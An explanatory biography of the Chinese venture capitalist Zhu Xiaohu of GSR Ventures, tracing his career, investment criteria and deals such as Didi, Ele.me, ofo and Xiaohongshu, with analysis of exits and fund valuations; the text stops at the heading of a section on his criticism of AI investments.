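# The career of Zhu Xiaohu (Allen Zhu), managing partner of GSR Ventures

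## From telecommunications student to venture capitalist

Zhu Xiaohu (朱啸虎), also known as Allen Zhu, is a Shanghai venture capitalist and the managing partner of GSR Ventures (金沙江创投), which invests in young, mostly Chinese technology companies. He became known for investing early in the ride-hailing company Didi and the food-delivery company Ele.me. He ranked 65th in 2016 and 42nd in 2018 on the Midas List, Forbes's yearly ranking of venture investors, according to KrASIA's *An investor’s biggest enemy is too much money*.

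More recently, Zhu has drawn attention for refusing to invest in large AI models. 饶 (2026), in *对话朱啸虎* ("A conversation with Zhu Xiaohu"), recalled that Zhu's remark about not investing in them had shaken the industry three years earlier. People still argue about it. 字母榜's *朱啸虎错在哪儿？* (2026) ("Where did Zhu Xiaohu go wrong?") tries to explain how the man who found Didi missed the AI companies that have since gone public, while 投中网's *夸朱总十分钟* (2026) ("Ten minutes in praise of Mr Zhu") defends him as someone willing to say plainly what he likes and dislikes.

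### How a venture fund works

A venture capital firm mostly invests other people's money. 吴 (2008), a Google researcher, described the arrangement for Chinese readers in *浪潮之巅 第十一章 幕后的英雄*, a chapter on venture capital. The outside investors, called limited partners (LPs), are institutions such as the endowments of Harvard and Stanford, plus some very rich individuals. The firm adds its own money to reassure them. Each time it raises money, it sets up a new legal entity, typically in Delaware or, for funds raised outside the United States, somewhere without corporate tax, such as the Cayman Islands. The registration papers state the maximum it will raise and what it will invest in. So a firm like GSR runs a series of separate funds, each with its own backers and a limited life.

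The fund then buys minority stakes in many companies, expecting most of them to disappoint. *造就中国互联网黄金时代的VC，为什么消失了？* (防冷涂的蜡, 2026), an essay on the rise and retreat of dollar venture funds in China, gives the example of a fund with 20 companies, of which 15 fail, four return a little, and one returns tens of times what the fund paid. Suppose such a fund puts $5 million into each company, or $100 million in total. Suppose also that the 15 failures return nothing, the four modest successes return one and a half times their cost ($30 million in total), and the last company returns 30 times its cost ($150 million). The fund finishes with $180 million before fees. If the last company had also failed, the LPs would have lost 70% of their money.

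If a fund invests the same amount in each company, its overall multiple is the average of the companies' multiples. In a fund of 20 companies, one company has to return 20 times its cost to pay back the whole fund. An investor can therefore be wrong about most companies and still be very good at the job, and a reputation like Zhu's can be based on a few successful investments. For the same reason, missing a huge winner can cost more than backing several failures.

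The LPs get their money when the fund sells its shares, which investors call an exit. Until then, any gain exists only on paper. The American firm IDG, an early arrival in China, paid about $300,000 around 1999 for 8.35% of the online marketplace Eachnet. When eBay completed its purchase of Eachnet in 2003, IDG received about $6 million, according to 防冷涂的蜡. For years, dollar funds followed the same pattern, raising money abroad, buying into Chinese internet companies, often through offshore holding structures, and selling after a foreign listing or a takeover. Zhu became a venture capitalist while that route was wide open. It has since narrowed a great deal, and in 2025 yuan funds raised 97.8% of the new money in China's private investment market.

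### Engineering, consulting and an insurance website

Zhu earned a bachelor's degree in telecommunications at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and a master's in international economics at Fudan University, also in Shanghai, according to *Allen Zhu*, GSR Ventures' biography of him. In the interview with 饶, he said he had studied computers. He then joined the consulting firm McKinsey in its Greater China practice. An early conference biography at TravelDaily lists him as a senior consultant there who worked on strategy, process redesign, cost reduction and IT systems.

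Zhu left McKinsey in 2000 to help start eBaoTech, a company that meant to sell insurance over the internet. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu had started only slightly earlier. "Everyone was trying to start internet companies and copy business models from the US," he later told the research service CompassList. Its profile, *“Sniper investor” Zhu Xiaohu*, is the fullest account of these years.

The website did not take off. CompassList attributes this to commercial insurance not yet being widely accepted in China, so eBaoTech would have had to persuade people to want insurance before it could sell it to them online. Few people were online, either. According to 防冷涂的蜡, China had about 8.9 million internet users in 1999, less than 1% of the population. That alone can't explain the failure, since Tencent and Alibaba faced the same shortage and survived. Weak demand for insurance looks like the better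 explanation, though it comes from a short passage in one profile and no sales figures support it.

eBaoTech soon changed customers. It stopped trying to sell policies to households and began developing back-end systems for insurers: the software in which an insurance company keeps its policies and processes its claims. Insurers needed such systems whether or not anyone bought insurance online. Zhu led the development of the core products and also ran the business in North and East Asia, including Japan, Korea, Hong Kong and Taiwan, according to TravelDaily's biography. So his seven years there gave him experience of building software and of selling it to large companies abroad, and very little experience of a consumer internet business that worked.

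eBaoTech continued after Zhu left, and by 2019 it served more than 200 insurers, including AXA and Chubb, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Commerce's *eBao, a Global Leader in Digital Enablement Platform* (2019). That article is promotional in tone, but the change of direction clearly gave the company a lasting business. Zhu's share of the credit is harder to determine. His biographies call him a co-founder. Zonebourse's *Xiao Hu Zhu*, which uses data from an outside vendor, also lists him as a founder, but the same vendor's description of the company names only Yuan Wu Mo and Andy Wang as founders. Zhu probably belonged to a founding group in which other people were more prominent.

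*朱啸虎北大演讲* (2026), a summary by 企业家杂志 that Zhu did not review, reports a talk he gave at Peking University in September 2026. He advised start-ups not to try to educate a market, and to look instead for a need that people already have and that existing products serve badly. His example was Didi and an older rival. The advice may also reflect the failure of his own website at eBaoTech, but that link is an inference.

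### Joining GSR Ventures

In 2007 a friend invited Zhu to become a partner in GSR, a venture firm. Sonny Wu and Richard Lim founded it in 2004, according to Zonebourse. AVCJ's 2015 trade-press article *GSR fuels its global ambition* also lists Wu as a co-founder. Fuller lists of the founders include James Ding and Robert Yeung as well. GSR stands for Golden Sands River, a translation of the firm's Chinese name.

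GSR invested in China but drew much of its backing from California. It was the Chinese affiliate of Mayfield, an established Silicon Valley venture firm, and shared Mayfield's offices in Menlo Park. Mayfield put money into GSR's first fund, which raised $75 million in 2005. The second fund closed at $200 million in January 2007, less than a year after the first had closed, according to Infrastructure Investor's *GSR Ventures raises $200m for early stage China tech fund*. Buyouts' *More GSR info* reported that with this fund Mayfield became a general partner, one of the parties that manage a fund, as well as a limited partner.

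GSR raised a third fund in 2008. Buyouts' *Mayfield affiliate GSR adds to fund III* reported, from a regulatory filing, that GSR had raised $365.25 million from 53 investors. China Economic Review's *GSR Ventures launches new China tech fund* gave a total of $383 million. The filing may describe the fund before its last investors joined, which would explain the difference. Zhu had no record as an investor when he arrived, but he didn't need one to raise money. GSR had just closed a fund, it had Mayfield's name behind it, and many of its LPs had already backed Mayfield's own funds.

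Many of GSR's 2008 investments differed from the consumer apps that later made Zhu famous. *Buyouts* listed investments in a maker of mobile-phone operating systems, a wireless technology company and a producer of light-emitting diodes. GSR and the American firm Kleiner Perkins both joined the phone-software company's first large funding round, which began at $4 million and later grew to $7.5 million.

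Zhu attributes the move to timing. He told CompassList that internet use in China had risen quickly in 2006 and 2007 to around 20% of the population, and that a founder who started then could get "double the results with half the effort." He has since argued, in an article that KrASIA published, that 20% penetration is a major turning point for any market. He pointed to the travel site Qunar and the classified-advertising sites Ganji and 58.com, which all appeared around the time PC internet use reached that level.

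Zhu put the 20% mark in 2005 or 2006 in the KrASIA article but in 2007 when he spoke to CompassList, so the number looks more like a rough memory than a statistic he was watching when he changed jobs. An investor who waited for 20% would also have missed the founding of Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, China's three internet giants of the time, which the KrASIA article says started in 1999 or 2000, when the industry was "just budding." The rule does fit the next wave of companies, which a newcomer in 2007 could still invest in. According to CompassList, Zhu used to attribute a large part of his success to luck, and arriving in 2007 was a good part of that luck.

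Zhu made "a few unprofitable investments" before smartphones spread, according to CompassList, which does not name them. TravelDaily's biography, written before he became known for the Didi and Ele.me deals, lists his e-commerce investments as the group-buying site Lashou and two online retailers, LightInTheBox and Moonbasa. GSR's later biography of him includes none of the three among its featured companies. The omission doesn't prove the fund lost money on them, but he evidently prefers to be remembered for other deals.

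### From managing director to managing partner

For most of his time at GSR, Zhu's English title was managing director. KrASIA used that title in April 2018, and it also appears in GSR's own biography of him, which has a 2020 copyright line, and in a 2023 speaker biography from the Milken Institute, an American think tank that runs investor conferences (Milken Institute's *Allen Zhu*). The Milken Institute's 2025 *Allen Zhu* lists him as managing partner.

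环球网's news report *金沙江朱啸虎“唱空”人形机器人 引发创投圈与机器人企业口水混战*, on remarks he made on 28 March 2025 about humanoid robots, calls him 管理合伙人, "managing partner." His title therefore changed, at least in public use, between the 2023 biography and the end of March 2025. No source gives a date for the change or describes a promotion. The usual Chinese form today is 主管合伙人, which Caixin's bilingual forum biography, *财新亚洲愿景论坛2024*, translates as "Managing Partner."

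The new title may not have changed Zhu's job. Around 2020, a CompassList article called him a managing director but also described GSR as the firm "which he leads." Official biographies also become outdated. The Milken Institute's *Allen Zhu* of 2026 still lists his focus as "internet, mobile and new media" and does not mention AI.

That 2026 page carries a notice that speakers provide their own biographies and that the institute does not independently verify them, which includes the deals they list. The 2023 biography credited Zhu with leading the Series A rounds (the first large professional investments) in Didi, Ele.me, the bike-sharing company ofo, the livestreaming app Yingke and the financial-data company Shanghai Great Wisdom. The same sentence in the 2025 and 2026 versions omits ofo but is otherwise unchanged.

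GSR backed ofo's Series A in February 2016, according to CompassList. Ofo is also missing from the featured companies in GSR's older biography, so the omission predates 2025. Zhu does not explain it in any of these sources. By the time of CompassList's profile, ofo was close to bankruptcy and tens of millions of users were waiting for their deposits, which would be reason enough to leave it out. The Milken text was revised without updating the whole list, since Xiaohongshu, the social app that 饶 named alongside Didi and Ele.me as one of Zhu's best-known investments, is still not on it.

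## How he chose companies and bought in

Zhu and his team review around 2,000 start-ups a year and back very few. CompassList counts 20 to 30 investments in his first decade at GSR and says five of those companies became unicorns (private companies valued at more than $1 billion). The investment count seems low for a firm with several partners, so it may cover only the deals Zhu handled himself. If he was already seeing 2,000 companies a year then, he turned down more than 600 for each one he chose.

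Zhu compares himself to a sniper rather than a machine-gunner, and says that any reason not to invest is enough for him to refuse. He first looks for a market that could produce a very large company, using three criteria he calls the 3S standard, and then tries to meet all the contenders in person. After that, he can choose one very quickly.

Founders know Zhu for meetings of less than 20 minutes, according to CompassList. DeFang writes in *The Monkey*, a KrASIA feature on well-known investors, that the limit is 15 minutes and that Ele.me's founder never got more than half an hour with him in ten years. Zhu rejected one founder after a single sentence, in which the founder said he was developing a navigation system for cars and also opening car washes. Zhu saw no sense in one start-up doing two unrelated things.

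### The 3S test

The three S's stand for significant, scalable and sustainable. The fullest definitions come from 企业家杂志's summary of Zhu's Peking University talk in September 2026.

Zhu looks for companies whose market is large enough to support a significant business. He also prefers products that people use often, ideally at least once a week, because users forget a service they rarely need. In *The Investor Behind Didi & Ofo*, an older essay first published on GSR's WeChat account, he similarly began by asking whether a business deals with a problem that is both painful and common.

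A scalable business can repeat what it does quickly and cheaply. A company that has to redevelop and reinstall its product for every customer cannot easily do this, and Zhu regards it as a service firm, however much software it writes. Housecleaning and beauty treatments are also hard to scale because the work varies from one customer to the next, whereas a taxi ride is much the same everywhere.

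Scaling also depends on who pays for the equipment. In the essay, Zhu priced a cheap car at about 100,000 yuan, so a million would cost 100 billion yuan, roughly all of the $15 billion Didi had raised by then. Didi therefore had to use cars other people owned. A million shared bicycles would cost only 200 to 300 million yuan, which he thought a start-up could afford.

A sustainable business can hold off competitors for a long time, and a large company can't easily copy or absorb it. Zhu favours platforms that connect many suppliers with many customers, since a rival would have to win over both groups. He measures how well a company can hold off competitors by its market share and how many users stay.

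Profit was more prominent in the older essay. Zhu wanted a company to know from the first day how it would make money and, ideally, to break even within three to six months. He warned that a project that took two years to recover its investment might turn into a Ponzi scheme, dependent on new investors' money. He also wanted a margin of safety, so that a company could still make a profit if things went worse than planned. He didn't count income from side businesses, such as interest on customers' deposits, as a business model.

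The criteria in the essay and the 2026 talk overlap but are not the same, and neither includes a minimum size for a significant market. Applying them therefore takes a lot of judgement. They are also easy to apply in hindsight, because almost any successful company will look significant, scalable and sustainable. Zhu's choice of Didi is more informative because several people have described what he could have known at the time.

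### Didi and Yidao

Zhu came to believe in ride-hailing in 2010, two years before Didi existed. He nearly closed a deal with Yidao Yongche, a start-up that offered cars with drivers, but decided it was too early. So few people had smartphones that Yidao had to give its drivers phones before they could use the app. According to CompassList, he looked at three other companies in the market before he approached Cheng Wei, Didi's founder.

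Cheng had left Alibaba in June 2012 and started Didi with 800,000 yuan. *DiDi's founder & how the ride-hailing giant comes into being* (Ning, 2022), an excerpt from a book on Beijing's technology district, describes the company's difficult first months. Cheng had paid an outside developer 80,000 yuan for an app that connected only about half of the calls. For 40 days, none of Beijing's 189 taxi companies signed up. The first to do so had 70 cabs, and its owner agreed while drinking with Didi's salesman. Cheng asked more than 20 venture firms for $5 million, and all of them refused.

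Zhu agreed to invest after half an hour. Cheng was so surprised to be approached that he wondered whether Zhu was a con man. Zhu said he accepted all of Cheng's terms because the team "knew exactly what to do and what not to do." The man with the car washes had failed on this point. Zhu had done somewhat more work than the half-hour suggests, though, since he had been watching the sector for two years and had at least four other companies to compare with Didi.

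The two men agreed that Didi should start with ordinary taxis. People in Chinese cities already took taxis and complained that they couldn't find one. Cheng had missed flights because of this. Didi didn't have to buy cars or hire drivers, and unlike Yidao, it didn't have to explain a new service to passengers. This contrast with Yidao is behind Zhu's advice in his 2026 talk not to educate a market. He added that a good entry point should let a company move up to more valuable services later. Didi could do this by adding private cars once people were used to the app.

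Zhu has also recalled, according to 字母榜, that Cheng told him Didi would make a profit once it reached 20,000 rides a day, and that he invested on that basis. Didi could conceivably have reached that target. Ning writes that its staff typically managed to install the app for seven or eight drivers a day. At eight a day, Didi would have had about 2,900 drivers after a year, and each would have needed to take about seven rides a day through the app. But Didi had almost no orders when it was looking for money, and passengers weren't used to paying online. 字母榜 also doesn't report how much Didi expected to earn from each ride, so nobody can check Cheng's profit forecast.

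Neither CompassList nor 字母榜 gives the price GSR paid for its first Didi shares or the size of its stake. According to Ning, Cheng asked other investors for $5 million, but he may have asked Zhu for less after 20 refusals.

Didi did rather badly on the third S, "sustainable." Large companies entered the market, and a subsidy war followed. Zhu told CompassList that GSR might not have invested if it had known this was coming. He now defines "sustainable" with an emphasis on the risk of large companies copying a start-up, and the Didi of 2012 would probably have failed that test. His experience with Didi may have influenced the definition.

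### Timing and judgement

Zhu says he turned down Yidao because smartphones were still too rare, but the figures don't fit this very well. CompassList's profile says smartphones reached 20% penetration, his usual turning point, in 2009–2010. By his own rule, Yidao was not too early when he rejected it. Drivers were also still short of smartphones when he backed Didi. Ning says in one place that 10% of drivers had one in 2012, and in another that 20 out of 100 did in Beijing.

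By 2012, smartphones were also getting cheaper and more passengers had them. Didi could begin with the minority of taxi drivers who already owned one, while Yidao had to supply the phones itself, which made each new driver expensive. Yidao's mistakes may also have helped Didi. Zhu told 饶 in 2026 that latecomers usually have the advantage in technology, because the pioneers have already found out, at their own expense, what doesn't work. He may well have been right to wait, but "too early" covers several differences between the two companies, and he may have recognized some of them only in hindsight.

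Zhu's success with Didi was partly luck. The company could not have existed without cheap smartphones, which he had nothing to do with, and his unprofitable investments before smartphones spread also suggest that timing mattered a great deal. But the 20 firms that refused Cheng had the same advantage of timing. Zhu's habit of meeting every contender best explains why he was still looking for a ride-hailing company after they had said no.

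Choosing the sector and investing early may have mattered more than which contender he backed. Didi later merged with Kuaidi, its main rival in taxi-hailing, so an investor who had picked Kuaidi in 2012 could also have ended up with a stake in the merged company.

Founders who got a quick yes from Zhu and went on to build large companies often tell the story, but nobody has published a list of the thousands of founders he rejected or checked how many of them succeeded. An investor who decides in 20 minutes must make some expensive mistakes, and without that list it is impossible to say whether his method beats a slower one.

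### Small first cheques

Zhu entered Ele.me and Xiaohongshu more cautiously. According to 字母榜, his first investment in each was only $250,000, and he usually tests demand with a small sum before deciding whether to add more. On Xiaohongshu, people shop and share posts about topics such as fashion, travel and food, according to GSR Ventures' *Xiaohongshu Social Media and E-Commerce Platform*.

A small first cheque pays for a few months in which the founders can show whether anyone wants the product and whether customers come back. Suppose a fund writes 20 such cheques, for $5 million in total. If five of the companies attract users, the fund can put another $5 million into each, bringing its total spending to $30 million. Only $3.75 million of that will have gone to the other 15 companies, compared with $75 million if the fund had put $5 million into all 20 from the start.

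The drawback is that later shares cost more. $250,000 buys 10% of a company valued at $2.5 million, but only 1% of one valued at $25 million. An investor who waits for evidence buys most of his shares after other investors have seen it too. He also needs the founders to let him into the next round. And the approach works only when founders can build and try out a product for a few hundred thousand dollars, as they could with a food-delivery service or a social app.

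GSR invested in Xiaohongshu's seed round in 2013 and again in its Series A, according to AVCJ's *China's GSR Ventures appoints first female managing director*. The sequence for Ele.me is less clear. According to his biography, Zhu led the Series A, but $250,000 would be very little for leading one. Either the cheque came before that round or the round was unusually small.

Accounts of Zhu's career give much less detail about how he came to back the livestreaming app Inke (also written Yingke). His biography lists Inke's Series A among the rounds he led, and CompassList counts the company among his successes, but neither describes his meeting with the company or the price of his first investment.

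### Who led which deal

Zhu's biography on the Milken Institute's website credits him with three of these four deals. The press credits him with Xiaohongshu as well.

| Company | Zhu's biography | Other accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Didi | Led the Series A | CompassList gives both Zhu's and Cheng's recollections of the deal, and they agree |
| Ele.me | Led the Series A | 字母榜 credits him with the first $250,000 |
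| Inke | Led the Series A | CompassList also names it as his investment |
| Xiaohongshu | Not listed | 饶 and 字母榜 credit Zhu; AVCJ and TechNode credit his colleague Zhang Yutong |

Even in Didi, Zhu invested after someone else had taken the first risk. According to Ning, Wang Gang, Cheng's former colleague at Alibaba, put up 700,000 of the first 800,000 yuan. DeFang calls Wang a co-founder and gives his investment as $10,000, but also says that a stake worth $1 billion was 10,000 times what he had paid. That implies an investment of $100,000, which is close to Ning's figure. Wang's money had almost run out by the time Zhu agreed to invest, after the other venture capitalists had refused.

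Zhang Yutong probably deserves most of the credit for GSR's investment in Xiaohongshu. When GSR made her a managing director in 2021, AVCJ called it her most significant investment. TechNode's *Moonshot AI 3 billion valuation overshadowed by legal dispute* (2024) also lists it among the deals that made her reputation. By then, Zhu and Zhang had fallen out over her shares in the AI company Moonshot, and each had a reason to care how people divided the credit. AVCJ's article is better evidence because it appeared more than three years before Zhu's public accusations against her.

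Zhu may still have had a part in it. In 2013 Zhang had been at GSR for only a year or two, while Zhu was already one of its senior investors, so Zhu could have approved the investment or argued for it. That would be enough for a journalist to list Xiaohongshu among his investments, but it wouldn't mean he found the company, and the Milken biography doesn't say he did.

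## When he sold, and what the investments returned

Zhu calls himself a conservative investor who sees no sense in burning cash to win a bigger market. Yet three of his best-known companies fought subsidy wars, in which rivals lose money paying users and suppliers to join them until one gives up or they merge. Didi fought Kuaidi, Ele.me fought Meituan, and ofo fought Mobike. The war with Mobike ended in ofo's collapse, but GSR had already sold its stake.

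### Why neither side could stop first

Suppose Didi and Kuaidi each have half the market, and each spends $1 million a day on discounts for passengers and bonuses for drivers. If both stopped, each would keep its half and save $1 million a day. If only Didi stopped, drivers would move to Kuaidi for the bonuses. Didi's passengers would then wait longer for a taxi, so some of them would move too, and more drivers would follow. Each company therefore keeps paying until it's sure the other will stop.

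Zhu told CompassList much the same: "Whoever stopped first would be out of the game." He has said GSR might not have invested in Didi if it had foreseen this, but he had some warning. Around 2011, more than a hundred Chinese group-buying sites fought for customers with steep discounts, according to CKGSB, a business school in Beijing, and Zhu had backed one of them, Lashou.

A merger ends the subsidy war because the two companies no longer have a reason to outbid each other. Didi and Kuaidi merged in 2015, and Didi took over Uber's Chinese business the following year.

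Early investors often want a merger sooner than founders do. A company in a subsidy war keeps selling new shares to pay for the subsidies, and each sale reduces the existing owners' percentage. Zhu gave this dilution as one reason he disliked businesses that depend on outside funding. An investor who starts with 10% and buys no more shares ends up with about 5.1% after three rounds that each give new investors 20% of the company. Founders have more to lose from a merger because the combined company needs only one chief executive.

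### From the campus to the city

Ofo began at Peking University, where it first tried to get students to share their own bicycles and collected the ones that graduates left behind. Few bikes came in and their condition varied, so ofo supplied its own. GSR joined the Series A and two more rounds in 2016. Zhu told CompassList that, even allowing for theft and damage, ofo could recover the cost of a bike in three months.

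Zhu estimated that each bike cost 200 to 300 yuan, so it had to earn about 2.2 to 3.3 yuan a day after repairs. Ofo later charged 1 yuan per half-hour (Mo 2018, *Alibaba Discloses Increase in Ofo Stake*). At that price a bike needed three or four short rides a day, which seems possible on a campus, where students ride to lectures and the bikes don't go far. Zhu said the campus market was "not that big," though he considered it proven.

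Ofo's founder, Dai Wei, was slow to expand beyond the campuses. According to local media reports cited by CKGSB, Tencent switched its support to Mobike as a result. When ofo did expand, it soon had more than 50 rivals, many of which charged as little as 0.1 yuan per half-hour. At that price, a bike would need 22 to 33 rides a day to pay for itself in three months.

Zhu said in August 2017 that ofo and Mobike together handled more than 50 million rides a day. China had about 23 million shared bikes late that year, which works out at roughly two rides per bike per day. At 1 yuan a ride, that would almost have paid for a cheap bike in three months, before upkeep. But the companies often charged much less, the bikes wore out faster than expected, and workers had to repair them and move them to where people wanted them.

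Investors kept funding ofo. In July 2017 Alibaba and the Russian firm DST led a $700 million round, which Didi also joined, according to Caixin Global's *Shared-Bike Specialist Ofo Races Ahead With $700 Million in New Funds* (2017). An employee later compared ofo to a poor person who wins a lottery but has to spend half the prize to keep the other half, according to TechNode (2019).

That August, Zhu was still praising bike-sharing for its fast returns and for the cash that users' deposits brought in, Zhou (2017) reported in *Early Ofo Investor Talks Up Quick Returns on Investments*. Ofo eventually couldn't refund users' deposits.

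### The failed merger

A month later, Zhu said that only a merger could make ofo and Mobike profitable, according to Shen (2018). The two companies had about 95% of the market by the end of the year, and Zhu called their contest a "war of attrition."

Dai refused to merge ofo with Mobike. He argued that competition drives innovation and improves services, and that investors "should understand entrepreneurs' ideals and determination," according to *Ofo Founder Rejects Mobike Merger, Says 'Competition Is Good'* (Tang, 2017). He may also have had a more personal reason. *Alibaba Is Said to Take Ofo Stake* (Tang, 2018) cites an unnamed person close to ofo as saying the merger plan had no post for him. Didi, which owned 30% of ofo and wanted the merger, had already sent three senior executives to work there.

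Dai did not stop the merger alone. Mobike's chief executive also ruled it out repeatedly, and The Information reported that both start-ups strongly opposed it. *Top Ofo Shareholder Didi Snubs Alibaba's Money, Nurtures Own Bike-Sharing Ambition* (Tang, 2018) reports that in January 2018 Didi, ofo's largest shareholder, used its right to block funding rounds to reject a proposed investment from Alibaba that every other shareholder had agreed to. Dai, ofo's founder, and Didi could each obstruct the other's plan while ofo kept losing money.

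A merger probably wouldn't have produced a profitable company. Meituan bought Mobike for $2.7 billion in April 2018, and Meituan's operating losses rose by 190% that year, largely because of Mobike. Ying-Ying Lu, who co-hosts a podcast on Chinese technology, told CKGSB that she saw no easy route to profit even for a merged company. But Mobike's investors had already sold at a good return. Ofo's investors could also have gained from a merger, by selling the combined company before its losses lowered its value.

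### Who bought GSR's shares in ofo

CompassList reports that GSR sold its whole stake in ofo within one month, but gives no date, buyer or price. "We respect the founder's choice but we are financial investors," Zhu said. CompassList also says he decided to leave before the battle for market share began, which can't be right. Tang still described him as an ofo investor on 19 December 2017, when ofo and Mobike had already driven most of their competitors out of the market.

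In January 2018 Zhu's brother-in-law, Ou Chengxiao, said at a public event that Zhu had sold the ofo shares to Alibaba for $3 billion, in a deal that valued the whole company at $10 billion. Shen asked ofo and GSR, and neither would comment. Yicai Global repeated the figure the same day, but its only source was Shen's report, so it isn't independent confirmation.

The price is almost certainly wrong. It implies that GSR owned 30% of ofo, as much as Didi, the largest shareholder. It also conflicts with Alibaba's annual report to the US securities regulator, which, as Mo reported, shows that Alibaba had invested only $343 million in ofo by March 2018, for about 12% of the company. Some of that money paid for new shares, so it went to ofo, not to earlier investors. Alibaba's affiliate Ant Financial also took part in the deal and may have spent more, but the filing implies that all of ofo was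 worth about $2.8 billion, less than Ou said Zhu had received for his stake.

GSR most likely sold to Alibaba or Ant between late December 2017 and March 2018. If it owned less than the 30% that Didi held, its shares were worth less than $840 million at that valuation, and perhaps far less. Mo doesn't name GSR as a seller, so even the buyer's identity is inferred from Ou's remark and the timing.

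Ofo raised another $866 million in March 2018. That year, Dai said he would refuse $10 billion for the company, according to the South China Morning Post's *Ofo's chief executive says he would turn down a US$10 billion offer*. In December, millions of users asked for their deposits back and ofo did not have the money. Up to 12 million people were still waiting for refunds in 2019. CKGSB gives the deposit as $15 and the South China Morning Post as 199 yuan, or $29, so ofo may have owed them between $180 million and $350 million. According to Yang, Dai admitted to his staff in late 2018 that he had made "some wrong decisions," but he didn't say which ones.

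CompassList adds that GSR "was said to be" the only investor to profit from ofo, but this is hearsay. Alibaba bought existing shares, and any other early investors who sold to it at the same price would probably have made money too.

In April 2018 Zhu complained that a flood of money had caused "serious distortion of the business model," according to KrASIA. After leaving ofo, he promised not to invest again in a business that couldn't survive without burning money. But GSR could sell its ofo stake at a profit only because another investor still had plenty of money and was willing to buy.

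### Ele.me and Didi

The sale of Ele.me is much better documented. Alibaba and Ant invested $1.2 billion in the company in April and August 2017, according to Alibaba's *Form 20-F*, its annual report for the year to March 2018. In May 2018 they paid $5.5 billion for all the shares they didn't already own. That purchase must have included any Ele.me shares GSR still held.

The filing does not break the payment down by seller. Each 1% of the shares in that sale brought its owner $55 million, which is 220 times Zhu's reported first cheque of $250,000. That comparison makes the investment look better than it was, because GSR probably put in more than the first cheque. The investors got out because Alibaba wanted a delivery business and was prepared to take over Ele.me's losses, not because Ele.me had merged with its rival Meituan. Alibaba warned its shareholders that Ele.me would reduce Alibaba's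 profits, at least in the short term.

GSR's proceeds from Didi are harder to establish. In August 2020 CompassList listed Ele.me and Inke as Zhu's lucrative exits but described him only as an early backer of Didi, so GSR may still have held many of its Didi shares. Didi listed in New York in June 2021 and left the exchange a year later. GSR's earnings depend heavily on how much it sold before, during and after that year, so they can't be calculated from the value of its stake on any one date.

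CompassList also reports that GSR was one of only five Chinese venture firms in a decade with at least two deals that each returned more than $1 billion. It doesn't name the deals or say whether GSR had received the money.

Rankings have a similar weakness. Zhu was on Forbes's Midas List for five years in a row from 2016, and KrASIA credits Didi for his place on it. The research firm CB Insights ranked him 13th among venture capitalists in 2019. But Didi didn't list until 2021, and Alibaba hadn't yet bought Ele.me in 2016, so much of his early reputation probably came from paper gains.

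### Xiaohongshu on paper

GSR's largest known gain, on Xiaohongshu (known abroad as RedNote), is still mostly unrealized. Unlike Ele.me, Xiaohongshu has not needed a rescue. It reportedly made a profit of about $500 million in 2023, and its revenue grew 40% in 2025 to about 42 billion yuan, mostly from advertising, according to 财经网's *小红书被传将递表港股，去年估值已达310亿美元* (2026) ("Xiaohongshu said to be filing for a Hong Kong listing; valuation reached $31 billion last year").

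In March 2025 one GSR fund reportedly held 8.47% of Xiaohongshu. At the company's implied valuation of $26 billion, the stake was worth $2.2 billion, about 91% of the fund. Three months later the valuation had risen 19% to $31 billion, and Xiaohongshu made up 92% of the fund, according to Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Rival RedNote Hits $31 Billion Valuation in Three Months* (2025), which relied on the fund's own documents.

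These figures are consistent. If the stake was worth $2.2 billion and made up 91% of the fund, the rest of the fund was worth about $220 million. If the stake's value rose 19% and the rest didn't change, Xiaohongshu's share would rise to 92%.

The table shows what the same 8.47% would be worth at each reported valuation, though GSR may have held a different percentage in other years. The 2021 figure comes from 国际金融报's *小红书被传将“秘密递表”港股，历史融资集结半个创投圈* (2026) ("Xiaohongshu said to be filing secretly in Hong Kong"), and the July 2024 figure comes from 财经网.

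| Date | Valuation | Basis | Value of 8.47% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | $20 billion | New funding round | $1.7 billion |
| July 2024 | $17 billion | Sale of existing shares | $1.4 billion |
| March 2025 | $26 billion | GSR fund's holding | $2.2 billion |
| June 2025 | $31 billion | GSR fund documents | $2.6 billion |
| Late 2025 | About $50 billion | Sale of existing shares | $4.2 billion |

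The $50 billion valuation of Xiaohongshu was based on the price a few investors had paid for small stakes, multiplied across every share. Nobody had offered that much for the whole company. Valued the same way, GSR's stake would have lost 15% of its value between 2021 and 2024, although Xiaohongshu was growing.

### The 2026 fund

By May 2026 GSR was raising about $350 million for a new China fund and using its stake in Xiaohongshu to attract investors. The Next Web's *GSR Ventures uses its RedNote stake* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that investors in the new fund might also gain exposure to Xiaohongshu shares through GSR's existing fund. The plans were preliminary, and GSR declined to comment.

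The existing fund is more than ten years old, and some of its LPs presumably want their money. If new investors bought those LPs' interests, the old LPs would receive cash without waiting for a listing, and the new investors would get a share in both a well-known company and a fund whose investments GSR had not yet chosen. But even if the whole $350 million went to buying out old LPs, it would cover only about 8% of a $4.2 billion holding.

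Setting the price would be delicate because old LPs want a high one, new LPs want a low one, and GSR manages money for both. GSR values Xiaohongshu at about $50 billion in its books, close to the price in the late-2025 share sale. A new investor who paid that price would profit only if Xiaohongshu's value rose further.

A listing would give Xiaohongshu a more public price. In June 2026 the company was preparing to file confidentially for a Hong Kong IPO, according to TechNode's *Xiaohongshu said to prepare confidential Hong Kong IPO filing this month* (2026), which cited Bloomberg. 财经网 relayed a report from unnamed people that Xiaohongshu had hired Goldman Sachs and the Chinese bank CICC to work on the listing. Goldman declined to comment. Similar rumours circulated in 2023 and 2024, but no listing followed.

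### What outsiders can't calculate

The old fund's LPs depend heavily on Xiaohongshu, which makes up 92% of the fund's value, so the fund would lose 46% of its value if Xiaohongshu's price halved. GSR did not plan this concentration, which arose because a small early investment grew much larger than the rest, as venture investors hope one will. The fund's other investments may also have done well, even though they make up only 8% of its current value, because a fund that sells a successful company and pays out the money no longer lists that company among its assets.

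To work out the fund's return, an outsider would need to know how much the LPs paid in and when, what they have received so far, what GSR deducts in fees and its share of the profits, and what the remaining shares will sell for. The dates matter because an LP who gets back ten times his money after five years has earned about 58% a year, while one who gets it back after twelve years has earned only about 21%.

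GSR's limited partners see most of these figures, so their willingness to invest again is some evidence of its returns. In 2019 GSR raised $450 million and 1 billion yuan, and Zhu said it had turned money away to keep its investments to $200–300 million a year. By 2026 it was offering a share in Xiaohongshu to help raise $350 million. This change may have little to do with GSR's results, because many American pension funds and endowments had stopped investing in China altogether.

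## How he became a public critic of AI investments

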